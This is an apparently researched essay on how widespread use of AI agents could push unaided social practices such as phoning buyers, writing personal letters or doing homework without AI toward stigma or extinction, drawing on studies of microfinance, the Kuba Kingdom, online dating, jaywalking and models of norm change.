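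If *u* is the pleasure of going out regardless of who is there, *c* is the cost of effort and *v*<sub>*ij*</sub> is what person *i* expects to gain from meeting person *j*, the best effort (up to the maximum of 1) is

*e*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*u*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v*<sub>*ij*</sub> *e*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *c*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A village has likely borrowers (B) and unlikely borrowers (N). Before the lender arrives, after dividing by the cost of effort, their best efforts are

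*e*<sub>B</sub> = 0.2 + 0.4*e*<sub>B</sub> + 0.2*e*<sub>N</sub>

*e*<sub>N</sub> = 0.2 + 0.4*e*<sub>B</sub> + 0.2*e*<sub>N</sub>

Everyone goes out half the time, since 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, and any two people have a 25% chance of meeting. Then the B households start borrowing, and their weekly repayments leave them with less to lend. Suppose this halves what N households gain from meeting them, so that 0.4 becomes 0.2 in the second equation and everything else stays the same.

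The N households cut their effort to 0.40. The tea shop is now emptier, so the B households cut theirs to 0.48, which gives the N households another reason to stay home. Efforts settle at about 0.45 for B and 0.36 for N.

| Pair | Chance of meeting before | Chance of meeting after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two likely borrowers | 25% | 21% | −17% |
| One of each | 25% | 17% | −34% |
| Two unlikely borrowers | 25% | 13% | −47% |

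The N households value each other exactly as much as before, but they lose the most contact with each other. They used to meet on evenings when they had mainly come to see someone else. (The real declines were much smaller than these.)

The model also predicts that other kinds of relationships will suffer, because people maintain them in the same places. In Karnataka, existing advice links between unlikely borrowers were 5.0 points less likely to survive in the microfinance villages (*p* = 0.006), even though the lender didn't give advice. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits the data but may not be the right explanation.

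### How much weight the village study can bear

The overall declines are weak evidence on their own, since neither passes the usual 5% threshold. A *p*-value of 0.077 means that if microfinance had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. The results for unlikely borrowers are much stronger. The researchers also developed their hypotheses from the Karnataka data before looking at relationships in Hyderabad, so the second study was a real test of those hypotheses.

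Both studies have weaknesses that *p*-values don't capture. In Karnataka, the algorithm classed about 54% of households as likely borrowers in villages without the lender, but only about 33% in villages with it, so the "unlikely borrowers" in the two groups of villages may have been somewhat different people. A simpler classification method didn't have this imbalance and gave similar results. In Hyderabad, the researchers had no survey of relationships from before the lender arrived and estimated who was linked to whom from partial information.

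The finding most relevant to extinction is that the gap in Hyderabad persisted. Two years after the loans had stopped, when people needed their neighbors again, the early neighborhoods still had fewer links than the late ones. The study doesn't show whether the links would have recovered eventually. It also didn't measure disapproval, and all of its results can be explained without it.

Formal finance doesn't always weaken informal relationships. Banerjee and colleagues cite a randomized study in Nepal in which people who received savings accounts were less likely to lose existing links and more likely to form new ones with people who had no account. In Kenya, access to savings accounts led people to give each other more money. Savings accounts may affect relationships differently from loans because they leave people with more to share and no weekly payment to make.

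These results are a poor guide to the size of AI's effects, because villagers depended on their neighbors for credit and an AI agent doesn't come with a debt. An agent might even give its owner more free evenings. The mechanism is more likely to apply, and it should matter most where people meet without planning to, like an office kitchen or a local selling group. If most sellers in Dana's group let agents read the posts, she might lose touch with another seller who has no agent either. The mechanism should matter less for calling one's sister, because the caller decides whom to call.

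The study also suggests a better way to measure such losses. Comparing AI users with non-users in the same office could show no difference if both had lost contact with colleagues. An employer would have to compare the office with a similar one where few people use AI, and should include relationships between pairs of non-users.

### Strong courts and weaker habits in the Kuba Kingdom

Informal practices also depend on what parents teach their children, which can change over generations. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) studies the effects of the Kuba Kingdom, a state that an outsider named Shyaam founded in Central Africa in the early 17th century. The kingdom had police, taxes, juries and courts of appeal. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river, shared ancestors with the central Kuba groups, according to oral history, but they never had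 a centralized state. The river largely determined who came under Kuba institutions, so the researchers treat the kingdom's founding as a natural experiment.

The experiment involved 499 people living in the city of Kananga, 80 of them Kuba. Each participant sat alone in a tent with a die that had three black and three white sides, and 30 banknotes totaling 3,000 francs, or two to three days' wages. Before each roll, she silently decided which color stood for herself and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen. She then put a note in the envelope for the party whose color came up. Nobody could tell whether she had changed her mind after seeing the roll, but honest participants would give away 1,500 francs on average.

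Participants in the dice game gave away 1,002 francs, so cheating was common in every group. Kuba participants gave about 112 francs less than the others, and the gap between the central Kuba and the Lele was about 141 francs. In another game, 10% of Kuba participants pocketed money they should have divided, compared with 3.8% of the rest. Those percentages represent only 8 Kuba and about 16 others, so the dice game is better evidence.

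Lowes and colleagues favor an explanation from a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. Parents want their children to behave well, but teaching them to dislike cheating takes effort, which is less worthwhile if courts and police will make the children behave anyway. Consistent with this, Kuba parents were less likely than Lele parents to say it was important to teach obedience, responsibility, tolerance and generosity, with a gap of 16 percentage points between the central Kuba and the Lele. For traits like imagination and independence, the differences weren't statistically significant.

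The researchers found no sign that differences in income, altruism, trust in foreign researchers or colonial investment explained the result. But the result comes from one kingdom, and the comparison with the Lele includes only 105 people. Other studies have linked good institutions to more honesty. Lowes and colleagues suggest that honest societies may be better at building such institutions, but the Kuba could also be unusual. The kingdom was also richer and more peaceful than Lele territory, according to accounts the researchers cite, so weaker habits aren't a reason to think its people would have been better off without courts.

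A similar process with AI would be slower and harder to notice than the change among the day-care parents in Haifa. Parents might stop teaching children to write thank-you notes because an agent will always send one. But in Tabellini's model, only enforcement between people who are socially close reduces what parents teach, while enforcement of dealings between distant people increases it. This matters for Dana because most Marketplace sales are between strangers. If agents policed only those sales, the model could predict more honesty.

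### Online dating and introductions by friends

American couples used to rely heavily on friends to introduce them. Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends as the most common way for heterosexual couples to meet, according to a 2017 national survey analyzed in *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019). About 39% met online, up from 22% in 2009 (Stanford News, 2019). Nearly every other way of meeting was declining (Institute for Family Studies, *Online dating is becoming the norm*, 2019). Even among couples who met online, fewer had help from a third person.

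At first, people who used the new channel faced disapproval. In Quartz's *Around 40% of US couples now first meet online*, Reuben Thomas recalls that people "used to make up stories" to hide that they had met online. Michael Rosenfeld told Stanford News that this stigma seems to have worn off. The use penalty therefore faded, much as it has among Microsoft's engineers. None of these sources suggests that couples who met through friends now face stigma.

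The figures don't show whether single people who avoid dating sites are worse off. The village study gives a reason to check, because friends who found their own partners online may have lost the habit of introducing people. Researchers could ask people who have never used a dating site how often friends offer to introduce them to someone, and compare the answers between cities where online dating is more and less common.

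Asking out a stranger in person is a different practice, and the evidence on it is weak. The New York Post's *Is it still acceptable to ask a stranger out in person?* reports a street poll in which the consensus was yes, and one woman called it "a lost art". The article also cites an online poll in which about 45% of men aged 18 to 25 had never approached a woman in person. Ashton's *Half of single men avoid approaching women for fear of seeming creepy* describes a dating coach's survey, which found that this fear held back 44% of men. But The Gentle Light's *Young men and dating* cites a figure that 77% of women aged 18 to 30 want men to approach them more.

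If those polls are roughly right, many men may be overestimating disapproval, and the practice could shrink even though people like it. But the women may have meant only that they want more *welcome* approaches, and the men may be right to worry about unwelcome ones. Greater attention to sexual harassment is another plausible cause, alongside dating apps. In a Pew Research Center survey, many Americans said it had made it harder to know how to behave on dates.

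### Breaking up in person

Breaking up in person has also kept its standing, even though phones and social media have made it easy to end a relationship without facing the other person. Most of the 4,860 American adults Pew surveyed in October 2019 for *Nearly Half of U.S. Adults Say Dating Has Gotten Harder* still favored doing it in person. Pew Research Center's *Public attitudes about today's dating landscape* (2020) reports that people largely regarded this as the only acceptable way to end a committed relationship. Few accepted breaking up online even with a casual partner.

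Breakups may differ from introductions because people valued the two practices for different reasons. A friend's introduction was mostly a way to find a partner, and a website can do that too. Breaking up in person is valuable partly because it is hard, and a message removes that difficulty. This fits the University of Kent finding that people judge AI use more harshly in social tasks than in practical ones.

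Pew measured what people find acceptable, which may differ from what they do. Some people who disapprove of breaking up by text have probably done it. Pew also ran the survey too early to ask about having an agent write the message.

### How jaywalking became an offense

Unlike these practices, walking in the street became deviant because people campaigned against it. Around 1910, most Americans in cities thought of the street as a public space for anyone, including children at play, who didn't endanger or obstruct others. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how car makers, dealers and motor clubs changed that view over the next two decades.

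Here too, people first disapproved of the users of the new technology. City people called fast drivers "joy riders" and "speed maniacs", and juries usually sided with pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have a device that cut the engine at 25 miles per hour. Voters rejected it after a well-funded campaign by the motor industry. The scare convinced the industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

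A "jay" was an ignorant person from the countryside. In the early 1910s, a jaywalker could be someone who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motor clubs and safety campaigners applied the word to people who crossed the street in the wrong place, and they spread its use.

- Public ridicule: at a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who was playing a jaywalker.
- Warning cards: Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed them to pedestrians in 1921. The cards explained that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horse-drawn traffic.
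- Newspaper statistics: a car makers' association collected accident reports from newspapers, decided who was to blame and sent its conclusions back to them.
- Schools: in 1925, 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a 12-year-old of jaywalking.

Ridicule mattered in Los Angeles, where pedestrians had ignored the city's early rules and the signs that the local automobile club had paid for. When a stricter ordinance took effect in January 1925, the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that everyone nearby turned to look. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club thought ridicule by fellow citizens was "far more effective" than anything else. In Bicchieri's terms, the offender and the onlookers learned from each whistle what other people supposedly disapproved of.

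By 1924, a standard dictionary included the new meaning. In the five newspapers that Norton searched, the word and its variants appeared in 124 articles that year, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

Cars would have forced many people off the road even without the campaign. Norton estimates that traffic killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. Fear explains why people became more careful, but the campaign better explains why they came to blame pedestrians. Its opponents tried to popularize "jay driver", but the term had no comparable backing, and a person with an expensive modern machine didn't seem much like a bumpkin. Many people kept crossing wherever they could despite the stigma.

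Today's penalty for using AI could therefore fade, or it could shift to people who don't use it. The stigma of online dating faded without shifting to people who met in other ways. With cars, disapproval shifted from drivers to pedestrians after an organized industry with a lot to lose found a way to blame pedestrians for real harm. A similar campaign would be easier against Dana's phone calls than against her handwritten letters, because someone could present unscreened calls as a fraud risk. Early signs would include a mocking name for people who do things without AI, and statistics from companies that sell AI agents about the harm those people cause.

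### The cases and the four outcomes

Most of these practices show signs of more than one outcome.

| Old practice and its competitor | Coexistence | Mark of effort | Stigma | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing from neighbors; microfinance | Yes, with fewer links | Not measured | Not measured | Partial, and not reversed two years after lending stopped |
| Teaching children to follow rules; the Kuba state | Yes, with less emphasis | Not measured | Not measured | Partial, probably over generations |
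| Introductions by friends; online dating | Yes, but declining | Not measured | No sign; early stigma fell on online daters | Possible if the decline continues |
| Asking out a stranger; dating apps | Yes | Some people miss it | Many men fear it; weak evidence that it exists | Possible among young men |
| Breaking up in person; messages | Yes | Yes, most people prefer it | No; it falls on those who break up online | No sign |
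| Walking freely in the street; cars | Partly, as many people kept crossing where they liked | No sign | Yes, after a deliberate campaign | No |

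## How to judge whether wide AI use would lead to stigma or extinction

Most experiments so far find that people disapprove of those who use AI. That disapproval could fade, as it did for online daters, or shift to people who don't use AI, as it shifted from motorists to pedestrians. To forecast what will happen to a particular practice, a researcher needs to know what would push people toward one outcome or the other, and what the early signs would be.

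### What people infer from an unaided message

Dana's buyers know little about her, so they may treat her way of writing as a clue. Suppose that 70% of sellers are careful, meaning that they describe their goods accurately and turn up on time, and 30% are careless. Suppose also that nobody thinks using an agent is good or bad in itself. A buyer gets an obviously unaided message and wonders how likely its sender is to be careful.

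In a market of 1,000 sellers, 700 careful and 300 careless, a buyer starts with a 70% chance of dealing with a careful seller. If 20% of careful sellers and 60% of careless ones use AI, 560 careful and 120 careless sellers write unaided. The chance that an unaided seller is careful rises to 560 / (560 + 120), or 82%. If 90% of careful sellers and 50% of careless ones use AI, only 70 careful and 150 careless sellers write unaided, and the chance falls to 70 / (70 + 150), or 32%.

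| Careful sellers using AI | Careless sellers using AI | All sellers using AI | Chance that an unaided sender is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 32% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 78% | 32% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 99% | 95% | 98% | 32% |

The total amount of AI use doesn't decide the direction of the stigma. When 96% of sellers use AI, an unaided message can be a better sign than it was at 32%, as long as careless people are the keener adopters. In general, the odds that an unaided sender is careful are

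(0.7 / 0.3) × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *k*),

where *a* is the share of careful sellers who use AI and *k* is the share of careless sellers who do. Unaided writing counts against Dana only if *a* is larger than *k*. If the two are equal, it tells buyers nothing, which would be one explanation for the null result among Microsoft's engineers.

When nearly everyone uses AI, as in the last row of the table, a gap of 4 percentage points hurts Dana as much as a gap of 40 points does in the second row. Buyers couldn't observe a gap that small, so they would have to guess, and an advertisement claiming that "serious sellers use agents" might influence them more than the facts would.

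The direction also depends on the trait being judged. Frequent AI users at work tend to be senior and well paid, so a stranger might take an unaided email as a sign of low status. But *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) finds that people consider messages labeled as AI-assisted less informative about the sender's moral character, so a considerate person has something to gain by apologizing without AI.

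An inference like this can create a non-use penalty without any injunctive norm, because the buyer avoids Dana only to protect himself. A norm would emerge if buyers began to think that she *ought* to use an agent. The inference matters less when buyers have better evidence. If good reviews already made Dana 98% likely to be careful, the adoption rates in the second row would lower that only to 91%.

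To spot this early, a marketplace could compare AI use among sellers with good and bad records of completing sales, and ask buyers which group they think uses it more. It would be a warning sign if reliable sellers started using AI more than unreliable ones, or if buyers started to believe they did.

### When a practice tips

Sellers also respond to what other sellers do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that would have to do something before that person joined in. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes, new technologies and walking out of boring lectures. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by time *t*, then

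*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

Suppose 100 sellers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The seller with a threshold of 0 gets an agent although nobody else has one. That is enough for the seller with a threshold of 1, those two are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 have agents. If the seller with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first seller would get an agent and nobody would follow, so two almost identical groups can end with very different numbers of users.

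Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation was below about 12.2, only around six people out of 100 joined, but just above that, nearly everyone did. A survey that reported only how keen people were on average would miss this difference.

Two offices could also end up with opposite habits by chance. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly across a large city, and groups of 100 form at random. About 37% of the groups will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will have one starter and nobody willing to follow. Over half of the groups would stay at zero or one participant, even though the city as a whole has enough willing people for everyone to join.

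The model's outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences between groups, partly because the model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity and so makes the outcome easier to predict. For example, someone who tries an agent on a whim can take the place of the missing seller.

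A researcher could estimate thresholds by asking sellers whether they would use an agent if 10%, 30%, 50% or more of the people they deal with did. Suppose 30% use one now and 45% say they would at that level. Use should then rise to 45% and keep rising until it reaches a level at which no more sellers would join. Stated thresholds may be wrong, so they are worth checking against what the same sellers do six months later.

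The question should be about people the seller deals with. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. He would stay out if he gave everyone equal weight. But 20 of the people are his friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers. To him, participation looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

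Tipping makes a practice rare, and may make it extinct if everyone it depends on has switched, but it doesn't make the practice deviant. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". For example, a marketplace where everyone uses an agent may contain very few people who think everyone should.

### How a misread norm can persist

People may draw that mistaken inference themselves. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, modeled how such errors arise and how long they last. Each person in the model can support a new norm (*x* = 1), support the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0), and picks whichever gives the highest value of

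*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*.

Here *b* is the practical benefit of the new norm, *c* is the downside of taking a position, *y* is the person's private attitude and *ỹ* is her estimate of the average attitude. Both attitudes range from −1 (support for the old norm) to 1 (support for the new one). The weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ represent how much she cares about acting on her own view and about fitting in, respectively.

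In a future office where everyone lets an agent write thank-you notes, one worker might mildly prefer to write her own. Her attitude toward unaided notes is 0.3, but she believes her colleagues' average is −0.6. Assume that *b* and *c* are both 0.2, as in the researchers' simulations, and that the weights *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.5, which are invented values. Speaking up for unaided notes then gives her −0.15, defending the agents gives −0.25 and silence gives 0, so she says nothing. If she learned that the average was also 0.3, speaking up would give her 0.30, and she would do it. If she cared much more about fitting in (*k*₁ = 0.2, *k*₂ = 1) and still believed the average was −0.6, defending the agents would give her 0.14. She would then publicly support a norm she dislikes and add to everyone else's misconception.

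Gavrilets and colleagues show that pluralistic ignorance, usually explained by silence and insincerity, can also arise when everyone is honest, because people change their own minds faster than they revise their beliefs about others. Others can't see that someone has changed her mind until she changes her behavior. Even after the first few people do so, the average behavior barely changes.

In the simulations, the misperception grows, peaks and then shrinks. It peaks sooner and higher in "loose" cultures, which tolerate unusual behavior, and lasts longer in "tight" ones, which don't. It eventually disappears, although the old norm can survive if enough people sincerely believed in it at the start. These results depend on simplified assumptions about how the two kinds of culture differ. Real misperceptions can be large, though. The researchers cite a study of 125 nations in which 69% of people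 would give up some income to fight climate change, but thought far fewer others would.

The same lag could affect today's use penalty. Workers may keep hiding their AI use after most colleagues have stopped minding it. If disapproval of unaided work ever took hold, it could also outlast the opinions behind it.

How long this would take depends on how often people get evidence of what others think. Some of the simulations show a society after 500 rounds of updating. If people saw relevant behavior five to ten times a day, 500 rounds would take two or three months. If they learned about their colleagues' views only once a month, it would take about 40 years. People see each other's messages constantly but may rarely discuss whether using AI to write them is acceptable, so their behavior could change long before their idea of the norm does.

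Researchers who compare private opinions with Krupka–Weber ratings to detect a misread norm would have to repeat the comparison over time, because a small gap might mean that the misperception has ended or has just begun.

### When people adopt AI to keep up

People can also adopt AI because they would lose out if they didn't, even if they wish nobody had it. The best evidence for this is *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Its two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

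The working paper *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. The subscription had no safeguards to stop the AI from simply giving answers. Parents gave a separate figure for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers compared the stated amount with a random sum. If the parent's figure was higher, the parent would get the subscription, and otherwise the money, so the best strategy was to answer truthfully. One participant in 100 actually received a prize.

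In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. It rose by about $11, or more than 60%, as use went from 20% to 80%.

All of these parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. This warning shifted parents' beliefs about AI's effect on thinking skills by 0.43 standard deviations but had virtually no effect on what they would pay (*p* = 0.747). However, 57% of parents who read the warning said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who did not read it.

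Further experiments found no sign that higher use made parents rate AI more highly or reduced support for a ban. Both effects would be expected if other parents' choices had convinced people that the product was good. When parents who favored a ban were asked why they let their own teenagers use AI, the most common type of answer, given by about 20%, was that children who didn't use it would fall behind. One parent wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers."

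The 60% figure may be somewhat high, because parents who see four scenarios in a row may feel they should give four different answers. When Bursztyn and colleagues showed each parent only one scenario, average willingness to pay was $17.98 at 20% use and $26.02 at 80%, an increase of 45%. Even the higher amount is less than half the retail price. Only about half of the people who took the comprehension test for the main experiments passed it and continued, so the sample may be more attentive than parents in general.

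Information can reduce demand. A stronger warning, based on a report reviewing a large body of research, lowered what parents would pay, though they still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

These results are not evidence of stigma. Parents were worried about their children's grades, and the experiments didn't ask whether they thought less of families who went without AI. Bursztyn and colleagues treat support for restrictions as a measure of the injunctive norm, but they asked parents only about their own preferences, and a parent may want a ban while wrongly believing that other parents don't. The results do make it plausible that unaided homework could become extinct even though many parents, perhaps most, wish it wouldn't.

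Whether parents wanted to ban a tool for everyone depended partly on its type. In a smaller experiment with 202 parents, 56% would ban an app that solves math problems, but 39% would ban an AI tutor that guides students through them. Higher use by other teenagers increased demand for both tools by similar amounts.

Several of the same researchers had already found a stronger version of this conflict on social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied college students who used TikTok and Instagram. A summary by Brookings (2026) reports that TikTok users would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, or $39 if fewer students on campus used it. But they would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which active users of a product would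 prefer that it didn't exist.

The social media result is stronger because students put a price on the collective outcome, while parents only answered a yes-or-no question about a ban. But the parents' study is closer to what might happen to Dana. She might pay for an agent because buyers have grown used to instant replies, yet still prefer a marketplace where no seller had one.

Asking people when they would use AI for a particular purpose can reveal this kind of trap. Someone is in the trap if they would not use AI when few others did, would use it when most did, and would prefer that nobody did. Rising use among such people suggests possible extinction but is a poor reason to expect stigma.

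### Whether polished text makes plain messages look rude

If Hancock and colleagues were right that cheerful suggested replies change what people expect from everyone, plain messages could come to seem rude. This would require AI to make messages more alike and more polite, and readers to start judging other messages by that standard.

There is good evidence that AI makes writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that language models preserve the core content but make the writing simpler and more uniform. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people's styles converge even when they write with models from different companies.

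Experiments in which AI rewrites everything exaggerate how much writing has converged. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which looks for traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts, treats its own rewriting results as an upper bound because researchers use AI selectively in practice. Some convergence is also useful, because shared conventions can make writing clearer and easier to evaluate (*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, 2026).

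Politeness is one of the features of a message that AI changes most. Chen and Chen (2026) found in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* that for every 10% of a message that AI rewrote, a reader lost 7.8% of the signal about the sender's politeness and 9.7% of the signal about the sender's toxicity. The loss was under 1% for sentiment, empathy, irony and topic. Rude and hostile messages changed the most, so mildly dismissive and openly hostile senders came to sound much the same.

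This could damage the reputation of unaided writers. Chen and Chen calculate that when half of senders polish their messages with AI, a ranking by toxicity finds 73% of hostile senders who write unaided and 6% of those who polish. If hostile people are equally common in both groups, about 92% of the hostile senders found will be unaided writers. A moderator looking at the flagged messages could easily conclude that rude people are the ones who don't use AI. That belief would then encourage the kind of inference that hurts Dana.

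People also seem to adjust their own writing. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 Americans discuss political controversies in small online groups. Some groups got AI suggestions that acknowledged other members' views and looked for common ground. About 37% of the messages in these groups came from the AI. The messages that participants wrote themselves were more positive than those in groups without AI, by 0.047 on a scale from −1 to 1 (*p* = 0.006).

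That effect is small, and it could have arisen because participants picked up the AI's tone, replied in kind to friendlier messages, or left the awkward replies to the AI and wrote only the easy ones. The discussions lasted 12 minutes in total, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone found plain messages rude.

Messages written without AI would become deviant only if readers judged them more harshly than before. The closest evidence is *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which reports that British readers of political writing trusted AI-assisted writers more than unassisted ones and found them more persuasive. This put unassisted writers at a relative disadvantage, but it doesn't show that readers' standards have risen. Readers may always have preferred confident, well-informed prose, and AI may just have made it more common.

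A direct test would have people read ten messages, either all polished or all plain, and then rate the same plain message for rudeness. If those who had read polished messages rated it as ruder, that would show that exposure to polished messages raises the standard for politeness, at least for a while. Repeating the test with people who get mostly AI-written messages at work would show whether the effect lasts.

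Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, suggest three signs that a phrasing learned from AI has become a norm and is no longer merely common:

- Correction: editors, teachers or software treat departures from it as mistakes.
- Expectation: people expect it from each other, so that leaving it out seems to need an explanation.
- Codification: it gets into templates, style guides or grading criteria.

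A teacher's rubric could meet all three conditions even if no one remembered that a chatbot wrote the original wording. Dana would face the equivalent if a marketplace flagged "yes still got it, come at 6" as unprofessional.

Polished language can also lose its appeal. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a marked fall in the use of "delve" in scientific abstracts after people publicly identified it as a word ChatGPT used often. Authors who still used AI had apparently learned to remove it. If readers associate smooth courtesy with machines, plainness could gain prestige.

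### How an AI that always cooperates could make cooperative people rarer

A practice can also die out because fewer people have the disposition it needs. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model mathematically how AI could cause this by making people behave better. The model is purely theoretical and uses no data on real users.

In the model, strangers meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. Ao and Wu illustrate the model with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

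There are two types of people, and nobody can see who is which. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction *b* when both sides cooperate. With *b* = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by defecting. They are willing to cooperate if they think the other person probably will.

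Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects cooperation with probability *q* gets 6*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when *q* is 1/2 or more. The general threshold is

(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

Only conditional cooperators cooperate, so if they make up less than half of the population, everyone defects. Even if a third of the population were willing to cooperate, an observer would not be able to tell.

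Now suppose people can act through a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or through an ordinary AI that leaves them free to choose. Each side sees which kind the other has picked. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that cooperation is safe, and cooperates. Being the first to choose a moral AI therefore turns a payoff of 1 into 6 when the other person is a conditional cooperator, and a payoff of 1 into 0 when the other person is selfish. This is worthwhile if conditional cooperators make up more than

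(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *S*) = 1/6

of the population. Moral AI can thus produce cooperation when their share is between 1/6 and 1/2, where there would otherwise be none.

But selfish people can also see the moral AI, and they know it won't retaliate. If a third of people are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 60% of them choose the moral AI. Leaving out the extra satisfaction, conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 on average and selfish people earn 1.80. Without AI, both would have earned 1. Both groups gain on average, but selfish people gain far more.

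Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs slowly become more common, as might happen if people imitate those who do well or raise their children to be like them. Conditional cooperators therefore decline from a third of the population toward a sixth, even though nobody disapproves of them. As they decline, fewer people want a moral AI, and eventually nobody uses one. The society ends up with no cooperation, as it would have without the AI, but with half as many people willing to cooperate if conditions improved.

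The result is fairly robust to small changes. If people could see the other side's choice of AI only half the time, the decline would stop at a third, because a commitment that others can't see attracts fewer users. If the moral AI occasionally let its user defect, it would be slightly more attractive, and the decline would go a little further.

A right to refuse a partner can change the result. Suppose either person can walk away after seeing the other's AI, and both then get a payoff between *S* and *R*. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. They all earn 3, so selfish people have no advantage and conditional cooperators' share of the population stops falling. But in other equilibria, selfish people still earn more. If the payoff from walking away is 0.5, they can do so even when conditional cooperators make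 up only a twelfth of the population, a level at which nobody would have used a moral AI in the original model. Selfish people don't earn less than conditional cooperators in any equilibrium, so refusal can stop the decline but can't reverse it.

Ao and Wu don't discuss how the favorable equilibrium would affect people who act without AI. Someone who deals in person is as free to cheat as someone with an ordinary AI. If people protected themselves by refusing to deal with anyone who wasn't bound to cooperate, they would presumably refuse Dana as well. The rule that preserved cooperative dispositions would then impose a non-use penalty on honest people who prefer to act for themselves.

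Several assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. In the model, people meet once, at random, and have no reputations, whereas a seller on Marketplace who exploited other people's agents would collect bad reviews. Each person's type is also fixed in the model, although people may become more trusting after many good experiences. Finally, the model assumes that agents can only cooperate, which is not true of most commercial agents.

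Payoffs should diverge long before people's dispositions do, so the easiest early sign to check would be whether people with strictly constrained agents get worse deals than people whose agents can bluff or break promises. If they don't, the pressure in the model is absent. If the deals are worse, researchers could look for changes in disposition by repeating simple cooperation games without AI every few years, in places where constrained agents are more and less common.

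### Forecasts for four practices

The mechanisms can work against each other, so the outcome for a given practice depends on which one would dominate. The judgments below are rough and consider what would happen if nearly everyone had an agent.

| Practice | What would probably matter most | Likeliest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning a buyer | Whether people still answer, and whether scammers are the main ones still calling | Extinction, with some stigma against unknown callers |
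| Writing a condolence letter | Whether thoughtful people keep writing their own | A mark of effort |
| Doing homework without AI | Competition for grades | Extinction, despite wide approval of the practice |
| Sending plain work emails | Whether employers write AI phrasing into templates and reviews | Coexistence, with stigma in some workplaces |

Of the forecasts, the one for phone calls is the most likely to involve both stigma and extinction. As more buyers stop answering, honest sellers have less reason to call, while a scammer can keep dialing because one answer in a thousand may pay. More of the remaining calls would then be scams, and buyers would be right to distrust them. Dana could lose her buyers this way even if they never came to prefer agents, much as villagers who never took a loan lost touch with their neighbors.

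Mourners currently infer good things about someone who writes a condolence letter unaided, and people don't compete to send one fastest. That inference could change if agents became so good at personal letters that thoughtful people began to rely on them too. A researcher would see the change in who uses the agents before seeing it in what mourners think of a handwritten note.

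## How to choose the practices that matter for social resilience

Phone calls to buyers may not be worth saving, even if they are likely to die out. Most practices that AI displaces are no great loss. Few people will miss waiting on hold to change a booking or writing to five plumbers for quotes. Keeping a practice also takes time. Writing 50 thank-you notes a year, at ten minutes each, takes more than eight hours.

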